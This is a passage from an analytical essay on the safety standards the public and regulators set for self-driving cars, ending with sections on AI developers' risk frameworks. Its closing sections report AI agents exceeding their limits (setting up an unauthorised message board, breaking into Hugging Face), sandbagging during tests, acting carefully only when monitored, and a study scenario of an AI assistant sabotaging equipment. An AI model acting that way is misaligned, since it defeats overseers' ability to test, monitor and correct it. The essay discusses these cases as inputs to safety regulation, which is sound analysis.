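| 5 | 200 | 80% |
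| 100 | 10 | 99% |

If w is 5, people would turn down machines that killed 250 people a year, although these would save 750 lives.

The formula uses only the number of deaths. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* imagines robotaxis that save 30,000 lives but break the law and kill 10,000 schoolchildren, and argues that the public would have good reason to care more about the children. If human drivers would otherwise have killed 40,000 people, these robotaxis have a safety factor of 4. But human drivers kill far fewer children in this way, so the robotaxis would be more dangerous to children. People could reject them for that reason alone, even if they thought a death caused by a machine was no worse than any other.

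### A factor of 5 and a factor of 100

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) surveyed 499 people in China and found that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones for people to tolerate them. Liu, Wang and Vincent explain the indirect method behind this estimate in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* and repeat it with 549 people in South Korea.

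Each participant read about either human-driven or self-driving cars, then saw a series of risks, such as one person in every 10,000 dying in road crashes each year. They rated each risk as never acceptable, hard to accept, easy to accept, or fully acceptable. For each type of car, the researchers fitted a curve relating the frequency of a risk to the share of people who rated it easy to accept or fully acceptable. The curves showed what risk a given share of people, such as half, would accept from each type of car.

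| Yearly risk of death | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Half would accept from human drivers | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 480,000 |
| Half would accept from self-driving cars | 1 in 450,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| Actual risk on the roads | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 5,300 |

For deaths, the ratio between the two types of car, averaged over acceptance rates from 30% to 80%, was 5.5 in South Korea and 4.7 in China. It was lower for injuries (4.0 and 2.4) and property damage (3.5 in both countries), so people seem to want the most extra safety where lives are at stake.

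Liu, Yang and Xu also propose a stricter standard, "broadly acceptable". Half of their participants hoped that self-driving cars would be about a hundred times safer than today's traffic. Insurance Journal (2018) compares that level of safety to that of trains and commercial flights.

Most of the factor of 100 reflects how dangerous people think the roads already are, rather than an extra demand on machines. As the table shows, half of the Chinese participants also wanted human driving to be about 90 times safer than it was. In the formula, w depends on the risk people accept from machines relative to the risk they accept from humans, so it is about 4 or 5 in these surveys.

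Even that estimate is shaky, because many people struggle to tell a risk of 1 in 100,000 from 1 in a million. Liu, Wang and Vincent checked it by describing taxis to young Koreans and asking them to rate how acceptable the risk of a ride was, from 1 to 10. A self-driving taxi as safe as the average human driver scored 4.0, against 4.6 for a human-driven taxi. When the researchers told another 120 people that the self-driving taxi was five times as safe, it also scored 4.6. Five times as safe was therefore enough, but the researchers didn't test whether two or three times would be too. They also reused the earlier ratings of the human-driven taxi instead of randomly assigning new participants to rate it.

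### What people want from a taxi driver and from a driverless taxi

In the first of three studies in *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021), 1,745 Americans used a slider to set the minimum safety they would require before accepting a ride. Half were asked about a self-driving car and half about a human Uber or Lyft driver. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that had 10% fewer accidents than the average human driver (a safety factor of about 1.1). Participants were less willing to ride in the car than with an equally safe human driver when the accident reduction was 75% or 90% (factors of 4 and 10).

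This matters for plans to introduce self-driving cars early. Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that allowing the cars once they are 10% safer than people would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they are nearly perfect. But if only one person in nine would ride in them, many of those lives would still be lost.

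In the other two studies, with 896 and 1,925 people, participants said what percentage of American drivers the car or taxi driver would have to be safer than. On average, participants in the larger study wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human to be safer than 68%. These percentages don't show how many times safer the car must be, because a car that is safer than 79% of drivers might have slightly fewer crashes than the average driver or far fewer.

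A few people accepted machines more readily than humans. In the study of 896 people, 19 would have ridden in a self-driving car that was among the worst 1% of drivers, but only one would have ridden with a human who drove that badly. The researchers suspect that the 19 were enthusiasts who wanted to try the technology.

#### Drivers who think they are better than average

In Shariff and colleagues' first study, the median participant thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like them. Such a driver would need a car with a safety factor of about 3 to be as safe as they think they already are. They could demand this even if their w was 1 and they didn't see the car as an agent.

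The slider didn't let anyone rate themselves as worse than average, which may have inflated the result. But when participants ranked themselves against other drivers in the second study, the median was still the 76th percentile. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) describes similar findings and concludes that "safer than the average human driver" is a poor selling point because most people don't identify with the average.

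This explains why people want any taxi to be safer than average, but not why they want more from a driverless taxi than from a human driver. In the third study, the researchers told half of the participants that most people overrate their own abilities, including their driving. These participants ranked their own driving lower, at the 61st percentile instead of the 73rd, and demanded less from human taxi drivers, but not reliably less from self-driving cars. This suggests that correcting drivers' inflated opinion of themselves would do little to remove the double standard, although *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) attributes the double standard to that opinion.

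### Which explanations need an agent

Several other explanations might account for the extra demand on machines. Most of them don't require people to see the machine as an agent.

| Explanation | Does it need an agent? |
|---|---|
| Intended harms feel larger | Yes |
| Harm from a protector feels like betrayal | No |
| Drivers think they are better than average | No |
| People tolerate imposed risks less | No |
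| One AI's misdeed counts against all AIs | Only if the misdeed has to be deliberate |
| People don't believe the safety figures | No |

#### Intended harms

Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske found in 2013 that people judge a harm as worse when somebody intended it, even if the damage is identical. This held for both general impressions and estimates in money, even when participants had an incentive to be accurate. If people think a driverless car chose to hit someone, the death might therefore seem worse to them than one caused by a careless human, and w would be above 1.

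People show little sign of thinking of self-driving cars in this way. *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026) reports that malfunction was the most common concern at every level of automation. Someone who worries about a malfunction is expecting an accident. People also see intention more easily in a human than in a machine, so intention should usually make human-caused deaths feel worse, which would push w below 1.

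Intention might matter more for an AI agent that writes out a plan to break into a company's computers. The surveys by Liu, Shariff and their colleagues covered only cars, so they can't show how much safer than a human employee such an agent would have to be.

#### Protectors that do harm

People react especially badly when something that is supposed to protect them hurts them, which psychologists call betrayal aversion. Shariff and colleagues describe experiments by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff (2003) in which people awarded punitive damages more often, and in larger amounts, when a smoke alarm caused a fire than when a refrigerator did. Neither device has goals or makes choices, so a device doesn't have to be an agent to produce this effect. The manufacturer pays the damages, though, so participants may have felt that the company had betrayed them.

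Another of these experiments suggests that the effect can be very large. Participants preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. Among 10,000 people, the first vaccine would leave 200 unprotected, while the second would leave 100 unprotected and harm one. If being unprotected were as bad as being harmed by the vaccine, choosing the first vaccine would mean counting that one harm as worse than 100 others. But most unprotected people may never catch the disease. If one in ten did, the choice would imply a w above 10.

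Companies often promote self-driving cars as a way to save lives, so a death caused by one could feel like a betrayal, unlike a death caused by a taxi driver. Shariff and colleagues warn that repeated promises of safety may make reactions to crashes worse, and suggest that advocates talk more about convenience. This is plausible, but their three studies didn't measure betrayal. Researchers could test it by advertising the same car to one group as a lifesaver and to another as a comfortable way to commute, then asking both groups how safe it would have to be for them to accept it.

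#### Imposed risks

People generally accept more risk from something they choose and control, such as skiing, than from something imposed on them. Liu, Wang and Vincent note that people find a technology less acceptable if it seems new or uncontrollable, and suggest that this applies to self-driving cars. A driver who switches to one gives up control and might reasonably want greater safety in return.

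Lack of control can't fully explain why people demanded more safety from driverless taxis than from human-driven ones, because passengers don't steer either kind. Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues also found that comfort with fully automated trains and subways rose between 2019 and 2025, while comfort with robotaxis fell, even though passengers control none of them.

Pedestrians and cyclists are a useful comparison because human drivers already put them at risk, and they neither gain nor lose control when software replaces the driver. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* cites a 2018 survey in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed self-driving cars more favourably than regular drivers did. We would expect this if drivers demand extra safety partly because they have to give up control, though pedestrians also have more to gain from safer cars.

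#### When one AI counts against all of them

In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) tested whether one AI's bad behaviour makes people think worse of other AIs. The 684 participants read about an assistant called Ezal, described as either an AI or a human. Ezal either did routine work or deliberately installed malicious software on company equipment as an excuse for falling behind. Participants who read about the sabotage thought worse of AIs in general when Ezal was an AI, but didn't think worse of humans in general when Ezal was a human.

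The researchers suggest that people see AIs as more alike than they see humans. The difference also depends on how broad the group is. In an earlier experiment with 720 participants, bad behaviour affected opinions of chatbot assistants as a group about as much as it affected opinions of human personal assistants. People have met thousands of humans, so one saboteur can hardly change their view of humanity, but their idea of AIs in general may be much vaguer and so easier to change.

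Ezal's sabotage was deliberate, so participants had to accept that the AI was some kind of agent. But people also generalise from mistakes. Manoli and colleagues describe 13 experiments by Chiara Longoni and colleagues in which participants held an AI's wrong decisions in government welfare programmes against other AIs more than they held a human's wrong decisions against other humans.

Judging other self-driving cars by one car's mistake can be quite sensible. If one robotaxi fails to recognise a pedestrian, thousands of others may be running the same software, while one human driver's mistake is little evidence about other drivers. It makes less sense to judge another company's cars by that failure. In surveys by the American Automobile Association (AAA), which Shariff and colleagues cite, the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73%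 in April 2018. Between the two surveys, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg and a driver using Tesla's automation died. Most of the people who became more afraid presumably feared other companies' cars too.

A crash can make people think that all self-driving cars are more dangerous than they had believed. In the formula, this kind of generalising raises their estimate of r but needn't change w.

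#### Disbelief in the safety figures

People may also demand extra safety because they don't believe what they are told about the machine. Liu, Wang and Vincent asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi with the average safety of all human drivers. Those who read that the taxi was self-driving found the risk less acceptable (4.7 against 5.4 out of 10), trusted its driving less (5.4 against 6.4) and felt much more fear (6.3 against 4.0). Lower trust statistically accounted for the difference in acceptability, but greater fear did not. A group of 273 Korean students showed the same pattern, although fear helped explain why they were less willing to ride.

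These students had just read that the self-driving taxi was as safe as the average human driver. If they trusted it less anyway, some of them probably doubted the claim. Suppose people suspect that a machine's real death rate is d times the stated rate. They would then accept it when

w × d × r ≤ 1

A required safety factor of 5 could mean that people weigh a death caused by a machine five times as heavily as one caused by a person (w = 5 and d = 1). It could also mean that they weigh all deaths equally but think the machine is five times as dangerous as its makers say (w = 1 and d = 5). The surveys can't distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters because good evidence from an independent source could reduce d but would not change w.

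*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) gives some evidence that trust matters. The study sorted 5,255 Americans into four groups by their attitudes to the risks of AI. The groups' views of how AI driving compares with human driving depended on how much they trusted AI, not on how worried they were about it.

When Shariff and colleagues carried out their studies, people also had good reason to doubt a claim that a self-driving car was 10% safer than a human driver. The researchers point out that it could take billions of miles of driving to show that self-driving cars are safer than people, and that smaller improvements take more miles to show.

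### What people say and what they ride in

These studies predate the spread of robotaxis in several American cities, and their participants were mostly imagining the cars. More recent surveys measured whether people feel comfortable with the cars or would ride in one, not how safe a car would have to be, so they can't update the factor of 4 or 5. They show that many people are still reluctant.

In an August 2025 YouGov poll of 1,002 American adults, 78% said they would choose a taxi with a human driver if the price and convenience were the same, and 9% said they would choose a driverless one. AAA's 2025 survey *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* found that 53% of drivers said they would not choose to ride in a robotaxi. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found in November 2026 that 73% of Britons were uneasy about driverless cars, the highest share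 of the eight countries.

Meanwhile, robotaxi companies have had no trouble finding passengers. Waymo was running driverless taxis in 13 American metropolitan areas by September 2026, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the company completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, a record for the state.

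The ridership figures don't show that people drop their safety demands once driverless taxis are available, because a small minority could be taking all the rides. If the typical customer rode five times a month, about 300,000 people could account for all of those rides, in a state of nearly 40 million. Batur and Pendyala found in early 2026 that about 7% of American adults had taken a self-driving ride, slightly less than the 9% who told YouGov that they would prefer a driverless taxi. Even in Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, only 5% of 1,280 residents surveyed had recently used such a service, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026).

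People's opinion of a company and their interest in using it can also move in opposite directions. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* reports that Americans' impression of the company got worse in 2026 while more of them considered using it. Someone might dislike the company because of its crashes and still find its taxis the easiest way to get home.

People may refuse to ride in driverless cars for reasons other than safety. In UC San Diego's *Americans Don’t Just Fear Driverless Cars Will Crash*, over 60% of Americans said that they definitely or probably wouldn't ride in a driverless car, and about 85% expected such cars to destroy jobs in ride-hailing and delivery. Someone who avoids robotaxis to protect drivers' jobs would not accept them even if they were 100 times safer than human drivers. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most Londoners were uncomfortable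 with self-driving cars but tended to believe they would one day be as safe as human-driven ones.

Waymo's cars have had 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers on the same roads, according to the company's own figures, which Slotkin quotes. That is a safety factor of about 17, well above the minimum Liu's participants would tolerate but well below what they hoped for. If people believed the figure and wanted only a factor of 5, most of them should accept the cars. Their reluctance suggests that they haven't heard the figure, don't believe it, or object to something other than the number of crashes.

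Ridership also counts only the people who choose to ride. A pedestrian who thinks robotaxis should be a hundred times safer has to share the crossing with them anyway, and isn't a customer who could stop paying. Regulators have to decide for that pedestrian how much risk is acceptable.

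## How safety targets for deployed systems are set

A regulator can set a safety target in two ways. A rate target limits how often machines may harm people, for example to one death per 100 million miles. A conduct standard requires a machine to do what a careful driver would do in the same situation.

Someone who applies a rate target treats harm as an accident, because they count injuries and miles without needing to know what the car had detected or why it turned. Applying a conduct standard comes closer to treating harm as an act, because examiners have to ask what the car had detected, what else it could have done and what it did. A car can fail such a standard without hitting anyone, as a learner can fail a driving test. But someone who applies a conduct standard still doesn't fully treat harm as an act, since examiners don't ask about a car's motives and courts apply much the same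 test to careless accidents.

### Counting crashes

In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry proposed a simple rate target for automated driving. Authorities should license it only if it promises less harm than human driving, a condition now usually called a "positive risk balance". If the balance is positive, risks that engineers can't remove are no reason to keep the cars off the road. The commission didn't say how large the improvement must be, so a safety factor barely above 1 would be enough, whereas people in surveys wanted 4 or 5. It also put the protection of individuals above other utilitarian considerations, so it didn't intend regulators to consider only total harm.

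To check whether a fleet meets this target, a regulator needs its crash count, its mileage and a human crash rate for comparison. Waymo is the only robotaxi company that publishes its driverless mileage, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by car insurers.

Waymo's newest comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five urban areas up to June 2026. The baseline is the average human driver on ordinary streets in the same counties, weighted towards the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because about a third of them go unreported to the police.

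Waymo's cars had 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death than human drivers would have had (about 3 instead of 58), a safety factor of about 19. They had 82% fewer crashes that caused any injury, a factor of about 5.6. They also had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists.

| Area | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Reduction |
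|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

A safety target set relative to human drivers is easier to meet where people crash more. Waymo's cars crashed slightly more often in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but their crash rate was further below the human rate in San Francisco, because people there crashed more than three times as often as in Phoenix.

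#### What the comparison leaves open

In *Rise of the machines*, IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) independently checked Waymo's record. They read the reports of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the cars did slightly worse than people, though they drove few miles there.

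The two studies agree that the cars crash less than human drivers, but they use different human baselines. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27, using only police reports and a wider area that includes Oakland. If a regulator required half the human rate, the limit would be about 3.4 on Waymo's baseline and 0.6 on the other. Waymo's own count for its cars, 0.67, would easily meet the first limit and narrowly miss the second. Teoh and colleagues left out minor incidents and counted 0.31, which would meet both. Whoever chooses the baseline has a lot of influence over who passes.

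Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. Waymo replies that crashes that set off an airbag also fell by 82%, and its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. This is good evidence against the idea that empty cars explain most of the reduction. Neither study covers freeways, and according to Quartz (2026), analysts also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped.

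Critics also object to the comparison with average drivers, some of whom are drunk or looking at a phone. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) makes this complaint in its headline. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers too, but nobody records how many miles people drive in that state, so their crash rate can't be calculated.

#### Whether anyone can compare deaths yet

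Waymo says its cars haven't driven enough miles for a separate comparison of deaths. The human drivers that Teoh and colleagues studied were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which would come to about six over Waymo's 271 million miles. A fleet with half the human rate would have about three, but a fleet no safer than people would also have three or fewer about 15% of the time, by luck. It would take roughly a billion miles to have a good chance of telling the two fleets apart.

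A company that had to prove a positive risk balance for deaths before launch could never launch, because it could gather the evidence only by running a large fleet. Waymo uses a "safety case" rather than these figures to decide whether a new version of its software is safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by tests, that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

### Driving as a careful person would

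Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, requires ministers to write safety principles designed to ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". According to *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, a government research page, this is also the legal benchmark for human drivers. The Act also aims for self-driving vehicles to make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. This second aim is close to a positive risk balance, so the Act combines the two kinds of target.

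In June, the government published draft principles in the consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026), which defines careful and competent driving by behaviour: controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules, dealing safely with other road users and adapting to conditions. Officials have already adapted the framework used to examine human drivers so that it can be used to assess vehicles. The consultation closed on 9 September, and the final principles should go to Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association.

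Some people asked for a numerical target instead, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The government declined because companies applying for permission have driven too few miles to prove they meet one, and police records are too patchy to give a reliable local baseline. The first reason is hard to dispute. Fredly (2026) reports in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* that California requires 50,000 miles of testing at each stage before a company can apply to deploy its cars. Even at Waymo's baseline rate, human drivers would have about 0.2 injury crashes in that distance, so a car several times as dangerous as a human driver could still finish the test without hurting anyone.

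The public seems comfortable with this approach. In government workshops, participants tended to describe good driving in terms of behaviour rather than statistics. People talk this way about drivers more than about appliances. But many participants found "careful and competent" ambiguous, and support for it was moderate, though it rose once they understood that the standard was higher than average driving.

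A draft United Nations regulation on automated driving uses almost the same words, requiring systems to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". The British government expects it to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopt it. Manufacturers would also need a system for managing safety, a safety case and a way to monitor their vehicles after sale. Those duties concern the company's conduct, so a manufacturer could fail them even if its cars drove perfectly.

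### A safe fleet that passes school buses

Suppose human drivers kill 40 people a year in a city. A driverless fleet takes over all the driving and kills 20. Its cars also illegally pass stopped school buses 500 times a year, though they haven't yet hit a child. These numbers are invented, but Waymo's cars have had a similar fault.

The fleet has a positive risk balance because it saves 20 lives a year. It fails the first principle of the British draft, which is to obey traffic law. It might also fail the sixth, which forbids a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, because the added risk here falls on schoolchildren.

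The regulator could ban the cars while school buses are running. If a tenth of the city's driving happens in those hours and people drive instead, about two more people will die each year. The ban would prevent more deaths than it caused only if more than one in 250 illegal passes killed a child, which is surely too pessimistic. A regulator who wants fewer deaths should leave the fleet on the road.

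The death rate is nevertheless a poor guide to whether the cars are safe around school buses. If one pass in 5,000 killed a child, the city would have one such death every ten years, and nobody would notice the danger in the annual death figures. The violations, though, happen more than once a day. The sensible course is to use the conduct standard to find the fault, order a repair by a fixed date and threaten a ban if the company misses it. Parents might still object that their children bear a risk so that other people can be safer, and a low death rate doesn't resolve that objection.

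#### California's freeway ban

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. The state's DMV barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November, calling its driving there "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

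Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt and nothing collided. Under a rate target that counts only injuries, the DMV would have had nothing to act on. Potter sees a conflict between the DMV's action and the company's overall record, which, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, "didn't stop California from tightening the rules". But that record comes from ordinary streets, so it couldn't have shown whether the cars were safe on freeways. The DMV had no published freeway crash rate to weigh against the cars' bad conduct.

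The DMV had also tried milder measures first, and it said the Burlingame incident happened despite earlier restrictions and repairs. It let the cars keep using ordinary streets. The condition for returning to freeways is a test of conduct, in which Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

### What it costs to wait

In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled many possible futures for self-driving cars to estimate how many lives an early launch would save. In nearly all of them, allowing cars that were only 10% safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. An early launch saves some lives at once, and the cars may improve faster when companies can learn from many miles on real roads.

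Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in a country, and machines start doing half the driving as soon as the government allows them to.

| Years | Reduction in deaths per mile | Lives saved a year, if allowed in year 1 | Lives saved a year, if allowed in year 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 10% | 50 | 0 |
| 6–10 | 50% | 250 | 0 |
| 11–20 | 90% | 450 | 450 |
| Total over 20 years | | 6,000 | 4,500 |

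Waiting results in 1,500 more deaths, even though the example assumes that the cars improve just as quickly without customers. If the cars needed five more years of testing to become 90% safer, waiting would result in 3,750 more deaths.

The usual objection to launching early is that early failures can set the technology back. In the first five years, machines that are 10% safer would still kill 450 people a year, and any of these deaths could make front-page news. Suppose the government bans the cars after two years and allows them again in year 11. The early launch has then saved 100 lives, and the cars go on to save 4,500, so launching early still saves slightly more lives than waiting. But if people no longer trust the cars and use them for only a quarter of their driving, the total falls to 2,350. The objection therefore depends on whether distrust would last beyond the date of a cautious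 launch, and on whether a cautious launch would avoid the scandal, since machines that are 90% safer would still kill 50 people a year in this example.

The evidence on lasting distrust is mixed. Teoh and colleagues write that two crashes, Uber's in 2018 and Cruise's in 2023, were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down programmes. But Waymo's driverless mileage in San Francisco, where the Cruise crash happened, grew from 70,000 in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024. So a crash can shut down one company's programme without stopping another's in the same city. Neither crash is a good test of Kalra and Groves's policy, because Uber's car was still in development and Cruise hid part of what happened.

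The British government defends its standard of careful and competent driving by arguing that a higher one would slow authorisation and postpone the expected safety benefits. Its consultation paper also cites research by the consultancy DG Cities, which found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support. If so, faster adoption after launch might make up for some of the delay, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

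A delay does more harm once cars are on the road and working well. In an earlier update, Waymo estimated that its fleet was preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. At that rate, suspending the whole fleet for six months would lead to about 23 more such crashes if passengers travelled in human-driven cars instead. This is a good reason for regulators to restrict a fleet only where it has a known fault, as California did.

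### Whether AI developers have set a target

Developers of general AI systems have no equivalent of the human crash rate, but many have published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of these against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%.

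None of the 12 companies stated how much risk it would tolerate in terms of both severity and probability, for example by requiring that a system have no more than a one in 100,000 chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people. Some companies stated only one of the two. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what chance of this it would accept. xAI set a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse, but set none for losing control of its systems. Google DeepMind wrote of its thresholds for misaligned AI that "we do not associate them with explicit risk acceptance criteria".

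Nearly all the companies scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input on how much risk to accept. Google DeepMind scored 10% for mentioning research and information from industry forums. British ministers, by contrast, held workshops and an open consultation before deciding how self-driving taxis should drive.

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written frameworks, not their practices, and companies may have revised those frameworks since. A developer might also fairly object that any probability it gave for a catastrophe would be a guess. But a company that releases a system has accepted some level of risk whether or not it states that level, and outsiders can dispute the figure only if the company discloses it.

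Some frameworks set safety targets relative to other developers. Anthropic wrote in its framework that it might lower its safeguards if a rival developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. Self-driving cars are also judged against other drivers, but the human crash rate changes slowly, whereas one reckless AI company could lower the standard for everyone with a single release.

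### Whether a harm rate makes sense for AI agents

A failure rate is a useful safety target when failures are frequent, separate and similar to past ones, as many AI errors are. For example, a company could reasonably limit how often its customer-service agent quotes the wrong refund, and check the figure every week.

An average failure rate is much less informative when copies of one system can fail together. Suppose 10,000 human clerks each have a one in 10,000 chance per day of deleting a client's files by mistake. On average one client a day loses files, and the employer soon learns the rate. Now suppose 10,000 copies of an AI agent share a flaw that has the same daily chance of being triggered, but in all of them at once. The average is still one client a day, but the losses come about once every 27 years on average, when 10,000 clients lose their files on the same day. The agents would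 have a 93% chance of completing their first two years without a deletion, so that record would hardly reassure anyone who knew about the flaw.

Waymo calculates the uncertainty in its crash rates with a Poisson model, which assumes that crashes happen independently. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary collisions, but not for a fault that affects every car running the same software. The three cars that entered the construction zone near Burlingame may have been a small-scale example of such a fault.

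Safety targets are also harder to set for a system that pursues its own goals. Stelling and colleagues warn that advanced AI might conceal dangerous capabilities during tests or get around restrictions, whereas a worn brake performs the same whether or not an inspector is watching. A low harm rate in testing would then be weak evidence of how the system behaves after release. They also note that aviation and similar industries became safer by learning from accidents, which may be impossible with AI if the first serious accident is irreversible.

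Conduct standards work better for rare disasters because inspectors can look for warning signs before anyone is hurt. One of the British principles is that a vehicle should drive itself only within the limits its makers designed it for. If the same rule had applied to AI agents, OpenAI's agents would have failed it when they set up an unauthorised message board, weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. Inspectors would have needed to decide only whether the agents had stayed within their limits, not whether they had intentions.

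But somebody has to monitor the agents, and OpenAI wasn't running its monitoring software on those tests. An agent that can hide its capabilities might also behave carefully whenever it detects a monitor. Courts and examiners have spent a century working out what a careful driver does, but nobody has done this for AI agents, so a regulator would have to start with a few rules that are easy to check. For example, it could allow a hospital's scheduling agent a certain number of double bookings per thousand appointments, but suspend every copy of the agent after a single attempt to change its own access rights.
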